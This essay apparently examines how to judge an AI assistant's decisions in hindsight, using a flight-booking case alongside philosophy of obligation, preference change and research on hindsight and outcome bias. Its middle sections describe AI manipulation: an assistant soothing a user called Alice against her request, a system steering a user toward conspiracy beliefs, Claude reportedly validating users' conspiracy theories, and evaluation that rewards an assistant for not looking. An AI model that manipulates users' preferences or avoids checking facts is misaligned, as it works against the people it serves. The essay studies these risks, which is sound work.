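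Researchers can calculate whether a question was worth asking if they build the task themselves. In *From Questions to Decisions*, an operator holds the facts missing from the agent's records and answers its questions. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate what each fact is worth without a human annotator. The benchmark includes controls for facts that leave the best plan unchanged, to distinguish an agent that asks useful questions from one that asks about everything. An evaluator of real bookings has no solver and must estimate the 1/6 and the 0.4 from past notices and cancellations.

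### Facts, beliefs or evidence

Blaming the assistant for not reading a notice, but not for failing to foresee a strike nobody had announced, takes a side in a philosophical dispute about whether what a person ought to do depends on the facts, the person's beliefs or the evidence. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), calls these positions the Objective, Subjective and Prospective Views and describes a case in which they conflict. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes B would be best, and the available evidence favours C. She ought to give A on the Objective View, B on the Subjective View and C on the Prospective View.

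The usual objection to the Subjective View is that it makes mistakes about one's duty almost impossible. An assistant that assumed there would be no strike, even with the strike notice open, would have been right to buy the cheap fare simply because it thought that was right. The philosopher W. D. Ross defended the view partly by arguing that doing what one believes best is always reasonable, whereas doing what is in fact best may not be. Zimmerman illustrates the second point with a doctor who throws a cloth over the drugs, picks one at random and happens to get the best. He replies that the example counts at most against the Objective View and does not establish the Subjective View.

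Zimmerman's main argument against the Objective View uses another version of Jill's choice. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, traces its structure to Donald Regan and Frank Jackson, and philosophers often call such examples Jackson cases. Drug B is certain to cure the patient partially. One of A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill's evidence gives each an even chance of being the cure. If a complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100, then A and C each have an expected value of −25, and B is worth 40. The argument goes as follows:

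1. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong.
2. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give B.
3. If the Objective View is true, Jill can know that giving B is wrong, because either A or C is certain to be better.
4. So the Objective View is false.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, so defenders of the Objective View attack the first. A review of Zimmerman's 2014 book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, suggests a reply for them. Conscientious people usually avoid what they know to be wrong because they can usually identify a permissible alternative. Jill can't, so she may knowingly choose a small wrong to avoid risking a much worse one. The reviewer admits it would still be odd for her to think "I know this is wrong" while handing over a harmless drug. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021) also tentatively defends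 the Objective View.

Smith's more damaging point is that the same argument defeats the Prospective View. Another doctor, Harry, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. He doesn't know the probabilities of the outcomes, but a reliable colleague has told him that leaving it untreated does not have the highest expected value. If he does nothing, the patient could at worst lose the use of a foot. With either treatment, she could lose the use of a hand, which is far worse. A conscientious Harry would do nothing, although he knows that this is wrong according to the Prospective View. Smith concludes that the argument is defective whichever view it supports, not that people should always minimise the worst possible loss.

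According to the review, Zimmerman responded by narrowing the evidence that counts to the justified beliefs an agent has actually formed, so evidence it has but hasn't used no longer affects its duty. The reviewer objects that someone who borrows a book and forgets about it surely still has a duty to return it. Likewise, if a user asked for a refundable fare at the start of a long conversation, the assistant arguably still had a duty to buy one even if it had lost track of the request by the time it paid. The narrower view also oddly implies that investigating changes what people ought to do, when they normally investigate to find that out. The broader notion of evidence is better for an evaluator because it counts the forgotten request and the unread notice.

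A similar example helps explain why the user's complaint on Friday sounds so convincing. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) describes ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts as flood water rises. The rescuers don't know which shaft the men are in and have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither drowns one. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither. But it also seems true that they ought to block shaft A if the miners are in A, and shaft B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts.

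To solve the paradox, Kolodny and MacFarlane deny that modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", is always valid. Andrić, in *The Case of the Miners*, instead rejects the two "if" sentences on the reading that produces the paradox. The user who lost the fare makes the same inference as the paradox's last step: if the crew was going to strike, the assistant should have bought the refundable ticket, and the crew did strike, so the assistant should have bought it. On either solution, an evaluator can accept that the crew went on strike without accepting that the purchase was wrong.

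On Monday the assistant could be guided only by the evidence, and this seems a sufficient reason to grade it by the evidence, even if Zimmerman's argument against the Objective View fails. One could say that "ought" has two senses, and that the user and the evaluator are each using one. Zimmerman objects to this view because Jill can give only one drug and wants to know which. An evaluator looking back doesn't have to choose, and can report both which ticket turned out best and which one the evidence supported.

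Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, asks which evidence should count, since an agent's evidence can change before it acts. If Jill asks a colleague who knows that A is the cure, the true answer seems to be "you ought to give A", although nothing in her present evidence favours A over C. Kiesewetter argues that what an agent ought to do later depends on the evidence it would have by then if it did everything it had decisive reason to do in the meantime. An assistant preparing to book on Monday has good reason to open the airline's page, so the notice counts. At the moment of payment, on this account, only the evidence the assistant already has counts. If it gets that far without looking, it has already made its mistake, which fits the flat charge of 17 for skipping the check.

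Kiesewetter also considers a colleague who knows which drug is the cure but shrugs when Jill asks. Jill should then give B. An assistant whose user never answers its question is in a similar position, and should choose the ticket that is best given what it already knows.

### Watching after the purchase

In one version of the flight case, the assistant could still have helped after the strike announcement. Suppose the Monday booking was sound, the crew announced the strike on Wednesday, and the airline offered passengers free changes and refunds until Thursday evening. The assistant said nothing, and the user heard about the strike on Friday. On Wednesday the assistant had a new decision to make, and the information available to it included the announcement and the offer. The strike did not make the booking a mistake, but the assistant's silence was an error that cost the user 400 euros.

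An evaluator can value monitoring after a purchase the same way as a check before it. If one trip in ten falls through, and the airline always announces this while refunds are available, monitoring is worth 0.1 × 400 = 40 per booking. If only half of the announcements come in time, it is worth 20. Checking the airline's site daily probably costs an assistant much less than that, but it might not be worth having a person do it.

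Whether someone will watch for the announcement can also change which ticket the assistant should buy. If the assistant knows on Monday that the airline refunds even cheap fares after a cancellation, the cheap fare is worth 360 at p = 0.4 and the refundable one 300, so the cheap fare is the right choice if someone claims the refund in time. An assistant that stops running when the conversation ends can't watch for the announcement or claim the refund. It should either buy the refundable ticket or tell the user to watch for the announcement. If it does neither, part of the fault may lie with the developer, who let it book tickets but gave it no way to follow up.

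*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested how well language models monitor a situation and respond to it. Each model placed stock orders for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier showed up only indirectly, through a weekly dashboard, and some signs were deliberately ambiguous. For instance, canal traffic fell in the same way whether a closure was real or a false alarm. A model could pay $30 for a briefing on the canal's true state, and before each order it had to write down what it believed was happening.

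The researchers compared each model with a program that was given the same dashboard and used probability theory to update its estimates. This is a much fairer standard than a reference given the hidden facts, because falling short of that reference could reflect either missing information or a failure to act on what the model knew. On a scale where 0 is the score of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is the program's score, the four models scored from −0.23 to 0.62. Yet all four identified 84–88% of the troubles, typically within a week, and the two models that scored below zero identified them slightly faster than the other two.

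Deb and Krishnan attribute the shortfall to the models acting poorly on correct beliefs, either by ordering too little too late or by paying more for protection than it was worth. The program used the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words, so some of the gap may come from missing information about how likely trouble was or how long it would last. Even so, a model that spots trouble early and still does worse than a rule that ignores all warnings is probably responding badly. Similarly, an assistant that cancels the flight at the first rumour of a strike would be making a mistake even though it was monitoring diligently.

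### How not looking can pay

An evaluator who counts only what was in the assistant's context rewards it for not looking. If an assistant never opens the airline's page, then based on its context p is always 0.1 and the cheap fare is always right, so its decision error is always zero. Another assistant opens the page every time but misreads one notice in ten and buys the cheap fare anyway. Its average decision error is about 2 euros per booking, so it gets the worse score, although its users are about 15 euros better off per booking than the first assistant's. Training on these scores could teach an assistant to stop opening pages, even if it had no motive to stay ignorant.

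People, too, sometimes avoid checking. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between two ways of sharing money with a stranger: $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the even split. In another version, participants saw their own payments but had to click a button, at no cost, to see the stranger's. The $6 option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5. Nearly half did not click. Among those whose hidden payments matched the first version, fewer than four in ten chose the even split. Apparently, many people who would have been fair if they had seen the stranger's payments preferred not to look.

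The legal doctrine of wilful blindness treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as though they knew it. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer. The company had asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents but had not told him about the copying. The court held that the doctrine applies only if the defendant believes the fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

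The assistant that never opened the airline's page would pass this test easily, because a 1/6 chance of a notice is not a high probability and nobody could show that the assistant avoided the page on purpose. Courts have reason to require both, since the doctrine treats a person as having knowledge they did not have. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the assistant should have looked can ask whether the check was worth the effort, without having to prove a motive.

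## When the user's preferences have changed

If a user regrets the ticket only because they lost interest in the trip after Monday, that is changed-preference regret, the amount called P in the four-part calculation. To report a figure for P, an evaluator needs evidence that the preference changed.

People often say they have changed their minds when they have only learned something about themselves. Suppose the user asked for a cheap seat near the engines and discovered during the flight that the noise gives them a headache. Their preferences stayed the same, since they never wanted a headache, but they didn't know the noise would cause one. This is new-information regret, unless the assistant could have known, for example because the user had complained about a similar seat after an earlier trip. By contrast, someone who used to enjoy window seats and now prefers the aisle has changed their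 preference.

### Asking the earlier self

To tell regret caused by new information from regret caused by a changed preference, an evaluator can imagine that the user had known the later fact on Monday. If the user would have objected to the purchase then, the new information caused the regret. If the user would still have told the assistant to go ahead, the preference has changed.

If the user would have refused the cheap fare on Monday had they known about the strike, their regret is about information. If they simply lost interest, no fact about the airline, the price or the destination would have made them object on Monday, so their preference changed. A user who found the wrong fare on the receipt would also have objected on Monday, but the assistant had that information all along. Regret about information can therefore still come from an error by the assistant.

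The evaluator has to leave out of the test the fact that the preference will change. Anyone who knew on Monday that they would not want the trip by Friday would object to paying for it, so including that fact would make every change of mind count as missing information. The chance of a change still matters to the decision. Suppose the user's booking history shows that they abandoned three of their last ten trips. If the Monday user cares about not wasting money, a 30% chance of a change of mind works like a 30% chance of cancellation. The refundable fare is then worth 350 euros and the cheap one 300, so buying the cheap one is a 50-euro error even if the user's preference does change.

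Changes in taste are harder to classify. Suppose a user asks an assistant in January to write their work emails in a short, blunt style, and in June says they hate how the emails sound. If a client has complained of rudeness, the January user would probably have wanted to know that, so the regret comes from new information. If the user became a manager in March, the evaluator has to ask how the January user would have wanted a manager's emails to sound. Only the circumstances changed if the answer is "warmer", but the preference changed if the answer is "exactly the same".

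But perhaps nobody complained, the user's job is the same, and they have grown tired of these blunt emails after reading several hundred of them. The later fact is then what it feels like to read that many, which the evaluator can't convey to the January user in a sentence. Making the January user read them all might produce the tiredness, so the test gives no answer here, because the evaluator couldn't tell whether it had revealed an existing preference or created a new one.

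In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that people can imagine pregnancy and parenthood before experiencing them. Even if they could not, she argues, a woman could rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on what others say about the value of these experiences. An evaluator could similarly ask how the January user would have reacted to hearing that most people tire of blunt emails within months. But Harman also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their own children exist. People who have written bluntly for years may likewise be attached to the habit, which could bias their testimony.

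The test also fails if the January user had no settled preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people often form preferences when someone asks about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures contain the same information. If the January user would have agreed to "concise" emails but refused "curt" ones, the evaluator gets a different answer depending on the wording of the question.

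Preferences can also reverse as an event approaches, even if the user learns nothing new. A user who chose a 6 a.m. flight to save money may regret it when the alarm goes off at four and be content again by lunch. The test would classify the regret at four as a change of preference, but that regret is weak evidence of what the user wants from flights in general.

### Misjudging one's own preferences

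People can be wrong about what they want even when they ask for it. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who regularly handle work email when they would like an AI to draft for them. The 16 scenarios covered every combination of four features: urgency, the effort of writing, the sender's importance, and whether the email was routine or novel. Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one from each pair in which they would rather have help, for a total of 750 comparisons. Afterwards they ranked the four features by importance.

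Participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06 out of 4, and effort averaged 2.18, but their choices depended much more on effort. How strongly they preferred help in a scenario had a correlation of 0.597 with effort and about zero with urgency. A simple rule that predicted individual choices by weighting the features by participants' stated rankings was right 57.7% of the time. The same kind of rule was right 58.9% of the time with equal weights and 61.3% with weights taken from behaviour.

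The mismatch is clear for urgency, but its practical effect here was only a few percentage points, and participants ranked effort almost as high. The study also compared stated reasons with choices about imagined emails in a single sitting, so it can't show how often such mistakes lead to regret. It does show that what people ask for can differ from what they would choose, even when their preferences haven't changed. A user who tells an assistant to draft every urgent reply, and then resents the drafts of one-line answers, may never have wanted those drafts. If the user would have rejected such a draft on the first day, the regret comes from learning something about themselves.

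An assistant that follows a sincere instruction has not made an error merely because the instruction misdescribed the user's preferences. Following it could be an error if the user had already thrown away twenty drafts of the kind requested, because the assistant also had those rejections to go on.

Memory may add to the problem. Participants cited urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but 66% of participants cited it in the survey at the end. Part of the increase is probably because each survey answer covered more themes. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't rely on what a user says in June about why they wanted blunt emails in January.

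### Being glad afterwards

Sometimes a user dislikes an action at first and is later glad of it. Their later approval doesn't necessarily show that the action was right, even though they have now seen how things went.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a case in which such reasoning works. She is choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child can reason the same way. She can correctly predict that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, yet it does not follow that she should conceive now.

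Harman traces the reasoning to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in the future, and that she won't then be worse placed to know the facts or to evaluate them. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, since it depends partly on whom a person loves. A mother can reasonably prefer that her child exists even if she thinks her life would have gone better had she waited. The fourteen-year-old does not yet have a child to love, so she lacks that reason.

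An assistant's mistake can have the same structure. Suppose the assistant books a flight to the wrong city, where the user meets their future partner. A year later the user is sincerely and reasonably glad of the booking, but it was still an error. Harman thinks gladness is a good but inconclusive reason to believe that an action was right, unless the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

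Harman is less sure about the reverse case, in which someone would reasonably regret an action that was both right and for the best. By regret she means wishing, all things considered, that one had not acted as one did. This would require a reasonable aversion as powerful as the mother's attachment. Harman finds no clear example, even among actions that lead to torture, and leaves the question open. The strike is not an example, because a refundable ticket would have turned out better.

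Harman writes about people choosing for themselves, whereas an assistant chooses for someone else. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) is about choices made for others, mainly by parents. In one example, an old French clown blessed his father on television for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown's approval does not justify what his father did. In another, a parent gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy about the money without endorsing the gamble.

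Howard's solution is to compare how the person would feel after each available option. If the clown would have been just as glad to grow up with unbroken legs, his actual gladness is no argument for breaking them. Unlike Harman, she thinks gladness about a single option gives no reason, even a weak one, to believe it was right. Her approach works well for the blunt emails. If the user is pleased with them in June, the evaluator should ask whether six months of warm emails would have pleased the user just as much. If so, the user's satisfaction does not show that the assistant chose the better style.

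### From regret to values

All these arguments assume that an evaluator can tell what a person prefers, but behaviour alone can't establish that. What people say and do depends both on what they value and on how they turn those values into words and actions, and an evaluator sees only the words and actions.

A user who writes "I wish you hadn't booked that" could honestly mind losing the money, could be happy with the ticket but hope for compensation, or could have tried and failed to hide their disappointment. Collecting more messages doesn't settle which is true, because the evaluator can always explain the same messages by assuming that the user has different values and expresses them differently.

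To make progress, the evaluator has to assume something more, such as that people who express regret usually mean it. This is sensible, but observing behaviour can't prove it, because checking it would require already knowing what people value. It also has exceptions, since a user writing to a complaints department has a reason to exaggerate their regret, and one writing in front of the colleague who recommended the assistant has a reason to understate it. Asking users whether they meant it helps only if the evaluator assumes that they answer truthfully.

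The same difficulty affects the earlier-self test. A user who asks for blunt emails in January and rejects them in June may have developed a new preference, or may have disliked blunt emails all along and chosen badly in January. The user's two messages are the same in either case, so the evaluator also needs an assumption about how well people choose.

### When the AI changes the person

If a user regrets an action because their preferences changed, the assistant is normally not at fault unless it caused the change. An assistant can create regret by persuading a user who is happy with the trip it booked to want a grander one. It can also remove regret by changing what the user minds, so that the user has no complaint to make.

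*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries satisfied her more than encouraging good habits did. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and sincerely approves, though the Alice who made the original request might have been horrified.

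Carroll and colleagues study such cases by adapting the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step to earn rewards. They replace the model's one fixed reward function, which scores each step, with a family of reward functions, written R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same person may score the same step differently at different times. When no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach, the designer has to choose which θ to use for scoring.

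| Whose preferences score each step | What the AI maximises | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at the start | The sum of R_θ with θ fixed at its first value | It holds people to preferences they would have outgrown |
| The person's at that moment | The sum of R_θ with θ updated at every step | It pays to make people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The sum of R_θ with θ fixed at its last value | Earlier objections count for nothing |

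In the paper's main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially scores this at −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the initial loss is worth accepting once there are at least three steps. If his final preferences are used instead, a single step is enough, because he approves of the exposure afterward.

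Carroll and colleagues consider the usual training from human feedback close to this last standard, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. Liang and colleagues delayed the judgement further, until the outcome was known, and this would not catch an assistant that had changed what the buyer wanted.

Something similar may already happen in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant validated, and who had then acted on them. The regret that the researchers describe came from other users, who had sent messages that Claude drafted. Someone who still believes a theory has little reason to regret acting on it. The researchers' definition of harm doesn't require regret, so an evaluator can apply it to contented users too, although a transcript often doesn't show what someone values or what they did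 next.

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, uses the person's final preferences. Let τ be the whole course of events up to time T, including the AI's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at the end. D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ by those final preferences. It is high if they would prefer a readily available revision of what happened, and low if they stand by it. An AI's way of acting is admissible only if

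D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

where ε_refl is the dissatisfaction that the designer is willing to tolerate.

This condition counts harms that people notice only later. But Alice's assistant satisfies it, just as an assistant that had helped her eat better would, because she is content in both cases. The condition also doesn't account for how people felt along the way, so someone who hated every month of a training programme and approves at the end gets the same score as someone who enjoyed it throughout. And the result depends on the choice of T, as it does for the traveller who is miserable at four in the morning and content by lunch. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest that designers could instead require endorsement over a period.

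Besides endorsement, they limit an AI's influence, meaning how far and how fast it may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They also forbid an AI from worsening, on average, the factual errors that shape what a person wants. If Alice's assistant had falsely told her that fast food was harmless, it would have broken this rule. If it had only changed the subject whenever she worried, only the limit on influence could have caught it, and only if the designer had made that limit strict enough. That limit compares average preferences with and without the AI, so an AI that was equally likely to push someone a long way in either direction might pass.

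The preferences people had before the AI influenced them have no automatic authority either, so judging everything by them is not necessarily safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI that scored everything by this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would dislike the life once he had it. A therapy chatbot that treated a user's first preferences as final might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. Parfit argued that a good theory of reasons must explain how our future reasons can have authority now, and Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees that they sometimes do.

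Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and conclude that each one either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. The most careful standard allows an AI to act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the AI would have to do nothing. They also note that the mathematics can't be used to tell which influence is legitimate, because the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, Bob's scores could equally describe someone who learns to love difficult music.

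An evaluator can identify the assistant's errors without deciding whether the user's earlier or later preferences are wiser. The evaluator measures decision error against the preferences the user had at decision time, plus any changes the assistant could have foreseen, as with the abandoned trips, because the assistant could act only on those. If the assistant itself changed the user, the evaluator can treat that influence as a separate decision and judge it by the user's preferences beforehand. Soothing Alice's worries went against her request, so it was an error even though she later approved. The fast-food orders are less clear, since she wanted them at the time but had asked the assistant in advance to refuse. The method is also hard to apply when an assistant changes someone through hundreds of small nudges over a year, because no single nudge looks like a decision and the person's tastes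 would have changed somewhat anyway.

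## How knowing the outcome distorts the judge

To judge Monday's booking fairly, an evaluator has to work from what the assistant could have known on Monday. But an evaluator who starts from Friday's complaint already knows about the strike. Hindsight bias can make the strike seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias can make the evaluator rate the booking decision itself lower because it turned out badly.

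Hindsight bias and outcome bias can each occur without the other. Suppose two reviewers have reliable figures showing that on Monday there was a 10% chance of the trip falling through. One hears that the trip went ahead and calls the cheap fare a sensible purchase. The other hears that a strike stopped the trip and calls the purchase careless. Neither shows hindsight bias, because they agree about the risk, but the outcome changed how they rated the decision, which is outcome bias.

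A third reviewer has no figures and must estimate p. She would have said 0.1 before hearing about the strike, but afterwards she says 0.15, which is hindsight bias. The cheap fare is the better purchase whenever p is below 0.2, so she still rates the booking as correct and shows no outcome bias.

With a stronger hindsight bias, she might have estimated p at 0.3 and found a decision error of 50 euros in a sound purchase, even if she reasoned perfectly from that estimate. Giving her the right figure for p would solve that problem, but it would not help the reviewer who called the purchase careless, because he already had the right figure.

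### Overestimating what was predictable

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with Israeli students. In the first, students read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students saw only the description. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible results, such as a British victory or a stalemate, as what had really happened. For most of them, that sentence was false. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four results.

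Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, with 80 to 100 students each time, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students gave a result a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For three of the results, students who didn't know what had happened gave probabilities of 11% to 14%, while those who thought they knew gave 27% to 31%. A similar rise would take a reviewer's estimate of p for the flight from 0.1, where the cheap fare is the right choice, to nearly 0.3, where it is the wrong one.

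Some of the rise could be reasonable. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who knows of four indistinguishable wars, two of which the Gurkas won. If the judge then learns that the Gurkas won another such war, the judge may reasonably raise the estimate of their chances above 50%. The first experiment alone therefore can't show that the students were wrong.

The other two experiments asked what someone who didn't know the result would have said, so Fischhoff could check the answers against those of students who didn't know it. In the second experiment, 80 students were told to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, but their estimates for the reported result were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, which involved 94 students, those who had read a result tried to guess the estimates of other students who hadn't, and they overshot by 8.7 points.

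Believing they knew the result also changed which facts students considered important. One sentence in the Gurka passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won considered this much more relevant than did students who had read no result, and those who thought the Gurkas had won considered it slightly less relevant. A reviewer deciding what the assistant should have noticed could make the same mistake. After a strike, a line in the fare rules about industrial action looks like a warning, even though it may have seemed like standard wording on Monday.

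Knowing the outcome can also distort memory. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. So a user who writes "I had a bad feeling about that airline" may be sincere but wrong about what they felt on Monday.

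Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures, the latter from 2024 and 2025. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. FORRT also reports that the same team successfully repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people, finding a smaller effect of 0.40. The two failures are weak evidence against hindsight bias itself, because researchers have found it in many other settings, including medical diagnosis. But they do make it unsafe to assume that every reviewer will be off by ten points.

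### Rating a decision by its result

In Baron and Hershey's studies (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988), participants knew the probabilities and understood that the decision-maker had no other relevant information. Hindsight bias therefore could not easily explain any effect of the outcome on their ratings.

In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

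| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good rather than a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | 0.70 higher on a scale from −3 to 3 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | 3.5 to 5.0 higher on a scale from −30 to 30 |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between gambles | 9.9 higher on the same scale |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions and the physician's future competence | 2.9 higher on the same scale for decisions, and 3.4 higher on a 0–100 scale for competence |
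| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | 18 of 56 became more willing after wins, compared with 5 of 55 after losses |

The third experiment is especially convincing because its gambles depended on a fair roulette wheel, whereas a participant might suspect that a physician knew something the description left out. In one gamble, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. A reviewer who learns what the refundable fare would have saved may be influenced in the same way, even though the saving depended on the strike.

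In the fifth experiment, outcomes led people to trust the worse decision-maker. Another student drew cards for both players, and a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix. In some versions, the student drew from the mystery deck first, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which was a sign that the mystery deck had fewer red cards, but not after a red one. Yet of the 29 participants who saw the student win, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and only one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the student lose, 12 became less willing and three became more willing.

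Baron and Hershey offer several explanations. Judging decisions by their results is usually a good rule, and people may apply it where it doesn't fit. A bad result may also draw attention to the arguments against the decision, although their second experiment supported this only for some of the cases. Some participants also seemed to treat luck as a skill, including one who wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

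In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case in a preregistered online study of 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. When the physician had made the decision, its average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient had made it, the effect was smaller (d = 0.77). Both effects are large, but nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the study didn't measure separately how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

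Baron and Hershey asked eight students from their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still rated successes higher. In the replication, by contrast, most participants apparently saw nothing wrong with using the outcome. Only 44 said that it should not count, and they too showed the bias, with an effect of 0.64. Participants answered this question after giving their rating, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Even so, a company can't assume that its reviewers share its idea of a good decision, and should explain to them that a sound booking may end badly.

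Knowing the outcome also distorts experts' judgments. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 practising anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases. The anaesthetists had to judge the risks themselves, so the results could reflect hindsight bias, outcome bias or both.

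### Language models as judges

An evaluator with thousands of bookings to review may give the job to a language model. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested several recent models for hindsight bias on 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In some sessions, a model estimated the probability of an outcome without knowing what had happened. In others, Jhang told it the outcome and then asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone.

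For some of these reconstructions, the models were told to set the outcome aside. With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower probabilities than they had without knowing the outcome. Fischhoff's students, given a similar instruction, gave probabilities that were 9.2 points too high.

Sonnet's reconstructed estimates were 3.93 points higher without the instruction than with it, and those of the higher Gemini setting were 0.85 points higher. Jhang's figures imply that, even without the instruction, Sonnet's reconstructed estimates were no more than about two points above its original ones, and Gemini's were still below its original ones.

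This is encouraging, but the reason for the low estimates is unclear. Jhang mentions that the models may have encountered these public test items before and that the wording of the question may have affected the estimates. Perhaps the models overcorrected. A judge that sets p too low after a strike would excuse an assistant that should have bought the refundable fare.

Models may also do worse on longer and more complicated cases. Jhang cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who asked models to compare clinical timelines and found that knowing the outcome shifted their judgements in a way consistent with hindsight bias. The record of an AI agent's long task is probably more like a clinical timeline than a two-line story.

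Jhang's test also provides little evidence about outcome bias, because the models estimated probabilities and did not rate decisions. A model could estimate p at exactly 0.1 and still rate buying the cheap fare as careless because of the strike. Nakayashiki's agents sometimes abandoned the more reliable tool after reading a lesson from one chance failure, which suggests that this risk is real.

### When an outcome is good evidence

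Outcomes can tell us something about decisions. If a bridge collapses, it is reasonable to suspect the engineer. Baron and Hershey accept this, and explain when it applies by distinguishing what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows and what both know. Only the judge knows the outcome. It can legitimately affect the verdict if the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks, because the outcome may be a clue to that information.

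An outcome is evidence about an AI's decision if the judge is missing a fact that the AI knew, and that fact affects both how likely the outcome was and which action was best. If the AI can look things up, the same applies to facts it should have looked up.

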